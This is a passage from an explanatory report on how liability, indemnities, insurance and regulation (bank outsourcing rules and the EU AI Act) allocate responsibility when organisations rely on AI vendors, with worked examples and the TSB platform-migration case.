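With no indemnity, the home saves the full $100,000. With a full indemnity from a vendor that can pay, it saves nothing, because the vendor would repay the whole loss. If the vendor's indemnity is capped at $1 million, the home bears $9 million of the loss and saves $90,000. If the vendor promises to repay everything but has only $2 million in assets, the home bears $8 million and saves $80,000.

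The home has a financial reason to monitor when it expects to recover less than $6 million, because its saving then exceeds the $40,000 cost. Above that amount, monitoring is still worth the money, but the benefit goes to the vendor. Economists call this *moral hazard*, in which a party takes less care because it no longer bears the cost of carelessness.

A non-delegable duty does not solve this problem. Under a full indemnity, the residents still collect $10 million from the home, which is what the duty is for. But the home then recovers that $10 million from the vendor, so it has no more reason to monitor than if it had owed the residents nothing.

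In practice the home would lose some things that no vendor repays, such as its managers' time, its reputation and perhaps its licence. If it stood to lose more than $4 million from families moving their relatives elsewhere, it would monitor even with a full indemnity. A large company that uses the same software for a minor product, under a brand nobody associates with it, has less to lose in this way.

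### What the vendor saves by testing

A cap also weakens the vendor's reason to be careful. Suppose the vendor could spend $15,000 a year per customer to test every update on footage from real bedrooms. Testing would cut the risk by half a percentage point, whether or not the home monitors, and so reduce the expected loss by $50,000 a year. The vendor would save 0.005 times the amount it would have to repay, so it has a reason to test only if that amount is more than $3 million.

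| Indemnity | Home saves by monitoring (cost $40,000) | Vendor saves by testing (cost $15,000) | Who takes care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | Home only |
| Full, vendor can pay | $0 | $50,000 | Vendor only |
| Capped at $1 million | $90,000 | $5,000 | Home only |
| Full, vendor has $2 million | $80,000 | $10,000 | Home only |
| Capped at $4.5 million | $55,000 | $22,500 | Both |

In this example, any cap between $3 million and $6 million gives both companies enough reason to act. Together they reduce the risk to 0.5%, and the total yearly cost of care and expected accidents is $105,000, compared with $140,000 with no indemnity and $165,000 with a full indemnity.

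Sometimes no cap will lead both the home to monitor and the vendor to test. If monitoring cost $80,000, it would still be worth buying, but the home would pay for it only if it expected to recover less than $2 million, and the vendor would still test only if it had to repay more than $3 million. Because the companies are dividing a single loss, shifting more of it to one weakens the other's incentive. They would then need a contract that directly requires the monitoring or the testing, or a rule that makes each pay for its own negligence, as New York's limit on construction indemnities tries to do.

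Today's model developers are much closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. If a developer's cap were $60,000, the same test would save it $300 a year for that customer. The developer's contract gives it very little reason to prevent a physical injury. Customers keep almost the entire loss from such an injury, so they have a strong reason to monitor. The usual worry about indemnities, that customers will stop monitoring because someone else will pay, therefore doesn't describe these contracts very well.

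The developer may still have other reasons to test. One test can serve every customer, so if 10,000 customers had contracts like this one, the savings would total $3 million a year. A well-publicised accident could also cost the developer far more in lost business than the contracts do. These incentives are weakest for faults that affect a small group of customers with an unusual use, such as using a general-purpose model to monitor bedrooms at night.

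Raising the caps might not fix this. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. A developer that tests for missed falls at night creates evidence that a resident's lawyer could later use. The numbers above leave out this effect, so they may overstate how much testing a higher cap would encourage. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for liability but concludes that government bodies or independent experts must also check developers' work in advance.

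### Vendors that cannot pay

An indemnity that the vendor cannot pay in full can be worse than no indemnity. In the fourth row of the table, the home monitors because it knows that the vendor has only $2 million. If it instead took the indemnity at face value, it would expect to recover everything and would not monitor. The vendor, with little to lose, would not test either. The risk would stay at 2%, and if the alarm failed, the home would unexpectedly have to pay $8 million.

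Lawyers and economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it is too poor or too thinly insured to pay for the harm it causes. Software makes the problem worse because the same fault can reach every customer at once. If a bad update causes failures in twenty homes, a vendor with $2 million available for claims has an average of $100,000 for each home.

The home itself may be judgment-proof. If it has $3 million in assets and no insurance or indemnity, it cannot lose more than $3 million, so monitoring saves it only $30,000 and is not worth the $40,000 it costs. A non-delegable duty on such a home would not fully compensate the residents or give the home enough reason to monitor.

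Some large companies seem to avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to small ones, which can go bankrupt before workers fall ill. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, using workers' exposure to carcinogens as a sign of future lawsuits. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. The increase may have other explanations, since new safety and environmental rules in the 1970s often treated small companies more leniently, which could also have moved hazardous work to them.

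Later evidence from Texas is more convincing because it comes from a change in the rules. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined what happened when the state required oil and gas producers to have financial backing for the damage they might leave behind. Small producers cut their output and their environmental record improved substantially, while most large producers carried on as before. This is what one would expect if the small producers had previously relied on bankruptcy to avoid paying for some of the damage.

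American oil spill law addresses the same temptation. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, generally makes a tanker's owner and operator liable for a spill, not the company whose oil it carries. An oil company could therefore reduce its exposure by hiring somebody else's tanker. To limit the harm, the Act requires proof, before a tanker uses American ports, that someone can pay for a spill up to a set amount.

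A hospital or care home with a non-delegable duty gains less by outsourcing to a small AI company, because it remains liable to the person injured. But a business can still put the whole service into a subsidiary with few assets, as property developers do with blocks of flats. The company that holds the duty therefore needs enough assets or insurance to meet claims, or it may be unable to pay the person injured.

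### When an indemnity improves safety

The case for indemnities is that they can put the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose the alarm misses falls in dim rooms, and the vendor could fix this for all 100 homes it supplies by retraining the software once for $200,000, or $2,000 per home. Each home would have to spend $40,000 a year on monitoring to reduce the risk by as much. A vendor that has to repay the homes' losses has a strong reason to retrain the software. Without an indemnity, each home might pay for its own monitoring, and the fault would remain.

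An indemnity need not make the home careless, even where the home's own monitoring matters, if the vendor can charge more when the home does not monitor. In the original example, a full indemnity costs the vendor an expected $200,000 a year if the home does not monitor and $100,000 if it does. If the price reflects that difference, the home again saves $100,000 by spending $40,000 on monitoring, so it regains the incentive that the indemnity removed.

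For this to work, the vendor must be able to pay and must know whether the home is monitoring. It could audit the home twice a year, or agree to repay losses only if the home can produce its weekly comparison of alarms and actual falls. Copyright indemnities already carry conditions like these. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, apparently from Google's terms, withdraws cover from a customer that keeps using output after the rightsholder has complained. OpenAI and Microsoft make their cover depend on the use of safety features. A model developer can often check that from its own servers, but it cannot check from there whether a carer went to see a resident.

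This also helps to explain why model developers indemnify customers against copyright claims but not injury claims. Developers chose the training data, and their customers cannot inspect it. The risk of injury, however, depends mostly on what the customer builds. A developer that charges a fall-alarm company and a recipe website the same price cannot charge each for its own risk. Because it does not know those risks, a low liability cap is reasonable.

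The excuse is much weaker for the application developer, which designed the alarm for bedrooms, sells it only to care homes and can find out how each home uses it. The developer is the most natural party to indemnify the home for missed falls, with a cap high enough to matter and conditions that require the home to keep monitoring. A small home is unlikely to get such terms on its own. State of AI suggests that medium-sized buyers negotiate for higher caps and allow 60 to 90 days for legal review, which is a lot of legal work for a home with forty residents. A trade association or a large insurer could negotiate once for hundreds of homes.

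### Insurance for AI accidents

Insurance creates moral hazard too, because an insured home no longer pays for its own accidents. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible. In the example above, the home would monitor only if its deductible were more than $4 million, far more than most care homes could afford. An insurer would instead have to require monitoring as a condition of the policy and check that the home was doing it.

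Many companies' existing insurance may not cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies, excluding any actual or alleged use of AI. It is not obvious how the Verisk wording would apply to a fall alarm that only sorts video into "fall" and "no fall" but runs on a model that can also write text. The home should settle this with its insurer before it installs the alarm. In Woodland, the swimming business's insurer decided more than fourteen years after the accident that the policy did not apply.

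Specialist companies have begun to sell the cover that general insurers are removing. Armilla, which offers policies through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses an AI system before insuring it and covers losses if the system later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard.

Policies like these give insurers a reason to pay for monitoring. Like the hospitals' shared registry, an insurer that pools results from many homes can notice a fault that one home would miss, but it may overlook a fault that affects only one home.

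## Banking: outsourcing the work but not the responsibility

Whether a care home monitors its fall alarm depends largely on its contracts and insurance. Financial regulators give banks less freedom. They let a bank outsource almost any technical work, but they prescribe much of its contract with the supplier and can fine the bank for supervising the supplier badly, even if no customer sues.

### What a bank's contracts must contain

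The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial companies. Under Article 28, a company that buys technology services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations. Before signing a contract, it must check that the supplier is suitable and consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the work.

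Article 30 lists terms the contract must include. The supplier has to help when something goes wrong with its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the supplier must also meet precise performance targets and warn the bank of anything that might stop it from meeting them. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator get unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. When the contract ends, the supplier must keep the service running while the bank moves to another, and the bank needs a tested exit plan. OpenAI's 2025 standard agreement, which offers one security audit report a year, would probably fall well short of these terms.

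The UK's outsourcing rules take the same approach. A bank remains fully responsible for any important function it outsources, and its senior staff cannot delegate their own responsibility. The bank must also keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier.

"Fully responsible" here means answerable to the regulator. Unlike the duty in Woodland, this responsibility does not automatically give a customer a claim for damages.

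### TSB's move to a new platform

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the following year and wanted it to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017. TSB engaged Sabis, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, to design, build and run the platform. Sabis relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), Sabis had no experience of managing a large number of UK subcontractors.

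TSB moved its customer data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not use internet or mobile banking. They overloaded the bank's phone lines and queued in branches, where the computers were also failing. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

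One of the causes was a test that TSB skipped. The new platform ran in two data centres at once, so that customers would still have a service if one failed. TSB had planned to test both centres together under heavy load, but in the weeks before the move, Sabis proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT staff agreed. They kept no record of the decision and did not tell the board, because they saw it as purely technical. After the move, errors in the two-centre set-up cut customers off from the app and the website. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the full test would probably have found the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank's other regulator, was slightly more cautious. Its *Final Notice* (2022) describes the decision as a lost opportunity to find some of the errors.

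### The letter from Sabis

TSB had earlier warnings but did not formally reassess whether Sabis could do the job. The few services it had already moved to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, had all run into problems. In October 2017 the chief risk officer told the board in a monthly report that TSB still could not understand its exposure to Sabis and its suppliers.

Instead, TSB asked Sabis for written assurance. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, Sabis asked its four most critical suppliers on 4 April 2018 to confirm that they were ready. It wrote to Abarca the next day, after hearing from three of them. Some tests were unfinished, but Sabis said it was comfortable that they would reveal no cause for concern. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats about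 outstanding work.

Abarca did not check whether Sabis had examined its suppliers' answers critically. On 17 April he assured the board, in a single paragraph, that Sabis was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied on. The board had a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but it did not have the letter. The regulator described the suppliers' assurances as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements about completed work.

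At Grenfell, companies assumed that somebody else had checked the cladding. At TSB, somebody did ask, but each company passed on the answer it got from the company below, and the caveats had disappeared by the time the answer reached the board.

### Fines for the bank and its chief information officer

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The fines concerned what TSB did before the move, including its failure to assess Sabis properly at the outset, and not whether it was putting things right for customers, as it had argued for years.

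The regulators had no enforcement powers over Sabis, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* points out. They had to prove only that TSB had supervised Sabis badly, not that Sabis had been careless. So, unlike the council in Woodland, a bank that supervised its supplier well could escape a penalty even if the supplier was careless.

TSB could still pass on much of the cost. TSB (2019) reported £330.2 million of extra costs and lost income after the move, and a provisional recovery of £153 million from Sabis. TSB's 2019 accounts record a further recovery of £39.6 million. Sabadell owned both companies, so the payments from Sabis stayed within the group. Common ownership may also help explain why TSB trusted Sabis so readily. The regulators still applied the outsourcing rules in full, because a sister company can fail just as an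 outside supplier can.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca personally. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, each senior banker has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the bank follows the rules. Abarca's responsibilities included the relationship with Sabis. The regulator found that he had relied too heavily on the letter, though it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It stated that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". The fine was set at 15% of his yearly income of about £777,000, and the discount reduced it to £81,620.

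A personal fine can restore some of the incentive that an indemnity removes, because the manager in charge could still lose their career even if the supplier repays all of the bank's losses. Abarca's case should also discourage managers from collecting paperwork just to protect themselves, which is the usual objection to such fines, because the regulator fined him for not checking what was behind the paperwork he had.

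### What it takes to supervise a supplier

A bank can hire contractors to build, run and even test its systems, but its own people must decide whether the results are good enough. In that narrow respect the duty is of the fourth strength, because the bank must make that decision itself.

A bank that outsources work therefore needs staff who can judge the supplier. TSB's consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the project, but its IT staff did not recognise that dropping the two-centre test created a risk for customers. The bank depended for much of its knowledge of Sabis on Abarca, who had been chief executive of Sabis's Spanish company before he joined TSB. He probably understood the supplier better than anyone else at the bank, which made it harder for his colleagues to challenge him. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned banks not to concentrate this kind of expertise in one person.

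Those staff also need evidence beyond the supplier's word. TSB had agreed to do without design documents for the new infrastructure, so it could not check that Sabis had built it as designed. This made testing more important, but TSB then cut it. TSB also never properly rehearsed a major failure with Sabis and its suppliers. Its main crisis exercises involved only its own executives and assumed that Sabis would fix any fault within days, but many faults took weeks to fix.

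Finally, the bank must be able to stop, and a right to end a contract is of little use if it has no alternative. TSB could postpone the move, and had done so once, but it could not realistically return to Lloyds' systems afterwards. Its other option was to have a new supplier run a copy of those systems, which the board gave up on 10 April 2018. The last of the four critical suppliers confirmed it was ready that same day, and Sabis finished its tests a week later.

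### AI that banks buy

Many banks now depend on AI suppliers' assurances much as TSB depended on the letter from Sabis. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that suppliers' AI was in 53% of the systems that mattered most to the firms, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had bought, compared with 77% for AI they had built, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. More than half found it hard to apply their usual model checks to a supplier's model.

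UK regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk, a bank should validate its own use of a model it buys and compare the model's output with actual outcomes. A bank that uses a vendor's model to flag fraud should be able to count how many frauds the model missed last month among its own customers. The regulator made AI adoption a core supervisory priority for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

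It is less clear how much checking would protect a senior manager from a fine like Abarca's. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from managers when AI causes harm (summarised in JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*). Abarca could have asked for the results of a test in two data centres, but nobody has an equivalent test to show that a general-purpose model is safe for every question a customer might ask.

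In the EU, a model that a bank rents online is normally a technology service under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, so that Act's rules on audit and exit apply. The EU AI Act adds duties for banks that use high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The guidelines, which also cover AI from outside suppliers, would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI, and would require firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and match their controls to each system's risk. In an earlier review, the authority found that some banks ran extra tests to compensate for what suppliers would not disclose, and that some had contracts requiring suppliers to tell them when they added AI to an existing product. Without such a contract, a bank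 may not know that an update has added a language model to its complaints software, whereas TSB knew it was moving to a new platform.

### Suppliers too large to audit

Critics object that a bank's right to audit its supplier means little when the supplier is Amazon or Google. A small bank has no bargaining power over either company, and its two or three technology specialists could learn little from visiting a data centre. If thousands of banks sent inspectors, the visits would become a security risk. Leaving a supplier is also hard because there are few alternatives. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers.

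Audit rights work even less well for AI models. An inspector can check locks, backup generators and access records, but a bank could not learn whether a model treats self-employed borrowers fairly by reading the model's internal numbers. It can learn more by testing the model on the bank's own loan applications.

Banks can meet part of the objection by sharing audits. The EU's Act allows a bank to rely on a pool of auditors if those auditors have the right skills. It also allows several banks to commission a joint simulated cyberattack on a supplier if separate attacks could harm the supplier's other customers. A group of European banks and insurers, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, already inspects large cloud companies together. Sharing spreads the cost and gives small banks access to better auditors, but it has the same weakness as the hospitals' shared registry. A joint audit may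 show that the cloud service is sound but miss that one bank has set it up badly. The Act therefore leaves each bank fully responsible for the effects of a joint test.

The Act makes an exception for the smallest firms, which may agree to hand their audit rights to an independent third party appointed by the supplier. This saves them an audit they could not afford, but an auditor that wants the supplier to appoint it again has a reason to be lenient.

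Regulators can also supervise the suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The UK Treasury designated those three and Oracle from July 2026, and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury Committee had also asked it to designate the major AI providers, but neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft do sell AI models through their clouds, but UK oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on.

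The European Union's supervisors can demand documents from a critical supplier and inspect its premises, although they need its consent for inspections outside the EU. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with sales of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. A supplier that cooperates but then rejects the supervisors' recommendations does not face this penalty. It must explain why it rejected them, and the supervisors can publicise an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service.

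Direct supervision in the EU therefore depends on whether banks can leave a supplier. If a hundred banks ran their payments on one cloud, a regulator would hesitate to order them all off it, and the supplier would know that. UK regulators can give a designated supplier binding directions, so they rely less on the threat of making banks leave.

The EU's rules would not have put Sabis under direct supervision, because they exclude suppliers that serve only their own corporate group. Direct supervision also does not relieve banks of their duties in either the EU or the UK. UK firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans, and a supplier's designation does not certify its quality. The supervisors look mainly at whether a supplier's service is secure and stays available. A model that is always available can still turn down creditworthy applicants, and the bank holds the loan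 records that would reveal this.

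## The EU AI Act: duties set by law and duties left to contract

The EU AI Act, which applies across industries, attaches each duty to a role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. A company that hands the work to a contractor normally keeps its role, and so keeps the duty. The Act does not say this outright, whereas the EU's banking rules state that a bank stays responsible for what it outsources.

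Most of the Act's duties concern *high-risk* systems. These are either part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or used for a purpose the Act lists, such as scoring loan applicants. The care home's fall alarm may be neither. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, but contracts that companies sign now may still be running then.

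### A hiring tool and the companies behind it

Suppose a supermarket chain gets 200,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that reads them and ranks the candidates. The vendor built the tool on a general-purpose model rented from a model developer. A staffing agency supplies people to check the rankings before the chain rejects anyone.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some tools from this category if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts a tool that profiles people. Ranking candidates on their personal histories is almost certainly profiling.

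The vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The agency has no role under the Act, because its staff use the tool under the chain's authority. If the agency ran the recruitment itself and sent the chain a shortlist, it would probably be a deployer too.

| | Vendor (provider) | Chain (deployer) | Left to contract |
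|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign competent people with authority and support (Article 26) | Who supplies the reviewers and how long they spend on each ranking |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life (Article 72) | Watch the tool in use and keep its logs (Article 26) | What data the chain sends the vendor, and how often |
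| Incident response | Report serious incidents, investigate and correct the fault (Article 73) | Suspend the tool and notify the vendor and the authorities (Article 26) | How fast the agency must speak up, and who pays while the tool is off |

### Using a contractor for these duties

The Act lets both companies use contractors for all three duties. Article 26 leaves a deployer free to organise its own resources for human oversight (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, requires companies to support AI literacy among their own staff and among people who operate systems "on their behalf" (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

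The chain would still answer to the regulator. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small company). The Act does not make the agency liable to that fine. EU data protection law is a guide to how courts might treat a contractor's failure. In 2023, in a case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can be fined for what a contractor does with personal data on its behalf, unless the contractor pursued its own purposes or departed from the agreed arrangements.

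The wording of each duty determines how much of the agency's carelessness the chain is responsible for. If the agency sends untrained reviewers, the chain has breached Article 26, which requires it to assign competent ones. But if a well-trained reviewer carelessly approves one bad ranking, the chain has probably complied. Essex County Council had no such defence when a qualified lifeguard failed to watch the pool. The monitoring duty is stricter. If the chain pays a contractor to watch the tool and the contractor never looks, the chain is in breach because nobody has monitored it. The regulator should still take the chain's own care into account when it sets the fine.

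One phrase in the Act seems to let a contract move duties. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider, "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise. If the chain rebranded the tool and offered it to its franchisees, it could argue that its contract left the provider's duties with the vendor. The phrase could also mean only that the two companies may settle who does the work and who pays. That reading is safer for the public, since a regulator has not signed the contract and may never have seen it. However, the Act omits the phrase for companies that become providers by substantially modifying a system, which suggests that lawmakers meant it to have some effect.

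### Human oversight at fifteen seconds an application

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The vendor can build these oversight measures into the tool or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

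No article of the Act sets a minimum time for a review. The chain needs about four full-time people to review the 200,000 applications at two minutes each, but only one half-time person at fifteen seconds each. The agency's contract will set the review time, and if the chain pays a fixed fee per application, the agency earns more by hurrying. The chain must give its overseers the "necessary support", and a regulator could reasonably decide that fifteen seconds per application falls short.

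The chain could even pay the vendor to supply reviewers for the vendor's own tool. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but not independence, and the vendor's staff may know the tool better than anyone. The Act does require independence from the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems, so the vendor could argue that lawmakers deliberately left it out of Article 26.

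The best counter-argument is that reviewers may have "authority" only on paper if stopping the tool would lose their employer a customer. The text probably permits the arrangement, but the chain would be unwise to rely on it alone. The chain has its own duty to suspend the tool when there is a risk, so it needs someone on its own staff who can suspend it and who hears about problems from someone other than the vendor.

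### Monitoring by the vendor's instructions

Suppose the vendor updates the tool in May, and it starts to mark down applicants with gaps in their work history, many of whom have been ill or are disabled. A reviewer who sees one application at a time will probably not notice, because each low ranking looks defensible and the pattern appears only in the totals.

The vendor is well placed to see this because it may have fifty customers. Article 72 requires it to collect performance data "actively and systematically", but its customers hold much of that data. Deployers must pass on information "where relevant", which leaves the contract to specify whether the chain sends its hiring results every week or only when it receives a complaint.

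The deployer must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions for use, which the vendor writes. A vendor that asks customers to check a dashboard once a quarter makes monitoring easy for them but makes its own faults harder to find. Banks and other financial institutions can meet this monitoring duty by following the governance rules for their sector.

Testing for bias against disabled applicants may require knowing who is disabled. The Omnibus allows both companies to use such sensitive data for the test if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, but it does not oblige the chain to run the test. It also requires that the data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, that would stop the chain from giving the data to the vendor, the agency or an outside statistician. This restriction, which protects privacy rather than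 safety, is one of the few places where EU law comes close to making a company do the monitoring itself.

Both companies must keep the tool's logs under their control for at least six months. The model developer may hold records that neither company can reach, so the vendor should negotiate access before it needs them.

### Who knew about the incident, and when

A *serious incident* under the Act includes a death, serious harm to health and a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against disabled applicants could therefore count. Once the chain identifies such an incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, and then the authorities. If the chain has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also suspend use of the tool.

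The vendor must report to the national authority as soon as it has established a link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the vendor or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the rule as making providers and, "to a certain extent", users accountable.

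The Act does not settle whether the agency's knowledge counts as the chain's. Suppose a reviewer realises on 1 June that the tool is rejecting disabled applicants unfairly, and the agency mentions it in its monthly report on 12 June. The chain calls the vendor the same day. The vendor has until 16 June if the 15 days began when the reviewer noticed the problem, or until 27 June if they began when the chain read the report. The chain's contract should require the agency to report such problems the same day and give reviewers a way to reach the chain directly.

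After reporting, the vendor must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. That rule does not bind the model developer, which could replace the underlying model and make the fault impossible to reproduce. Only a contract requiring the developer to keep the old version available would prevent this.

Contracts can also make suspension more expensive. If the chain turns the tool off, it has to read nearly 4,000 applications a week by hand, and it may still owe the vendor its subscription fee. The Act does not prohibit a term requiring payment during suspension, even though the term gives the chain a reason to delay suspending the tool.

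### The vendor's agreement with the model developer

Article 25 requires the vendor and the companies that supply parts of its tool to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus version explicitly mentions AI models and sets fines for breaches at the same level as those for Article 26. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

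The duty to reach an agreement under Article 25 could give small vendors some bargaining power, because it falls on the model developer as well as the vendor. Standard terms that offer a model "as is" hardly meet it. But the agreement concerns only information and assistance, so a developer can comply with Article 25 and still limit its liability to twelve months' fees.

Suppose instead that the chain never bought a hiring tool and its recruiters paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a ranking. The chain becomes a provider because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It would then have to run post-market monitoring and ensure that a system it did not build meets the Act's design requirements. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's original provider to help by supplying documents, information about known failures and access for testing. That duty does not apply if the original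 provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The chain would then have the heaviest duties in the Act and no right to the information it needs to perform them, so it would be sensible to stop using the chatbot to rank candidates.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Incident reporting starts on 2 August 2026, according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Article 72 has the same start date. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates, so the two articles have little practical effect for now.

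If the vendor puts its tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the tool until its design changes significantly, and the vendor may keep selling the same version to new customers. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

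Some rules already apply. Since February 2025, the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and required companies to support AI literacy. Rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026. National authorities gained their enforcement powers the same month, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority.

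Companies preparing for 2027 have limited guidance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus also requires guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which could settle whether a vendor may supply its customers' overseers, but it set no date for them. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

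### What model developers must report and share

Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the Act's requirement that they do so "without undue delay".

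A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for this. A developer that signs it agrees to make a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also agrees to tell its customers and other outsiders how to report incidents to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Developers that refuse still have the duties in the Act itself. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

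The Act also requires model developers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits. Under the code, developers have 14 days to answer a request for further necessary information, except in unusual circumstances. The hiring tool's vendor could ask how the new model treats missing dates in a document, but it has to know to ask. Incident reports go to the AI Office, so a vendor that wants prompt warning of problems other customers have found should require it in its contract.

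If an update to the model caused the hiring tool's fault, the case would involve two regulators. The AI Office supervises the model developer, while a national authority supervises the vendor and the chain. If one company had made both the model and the tool, the AI Office would have supervised both.

### What injured people can claim

The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator, and it will let a rejected applicant ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision, but it does not create a right to damages. A separate 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made damages easier to win. A court could have presumed that a deployer's failure to monitor or suspend a system as instructed led to the output that harmed someone. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

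The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants therefore depend on national law. In Germany, for example, someone can claim damages for the breach of a statute intended to protect people like them, but a court would first have to decide that Article 26 is such a statute.

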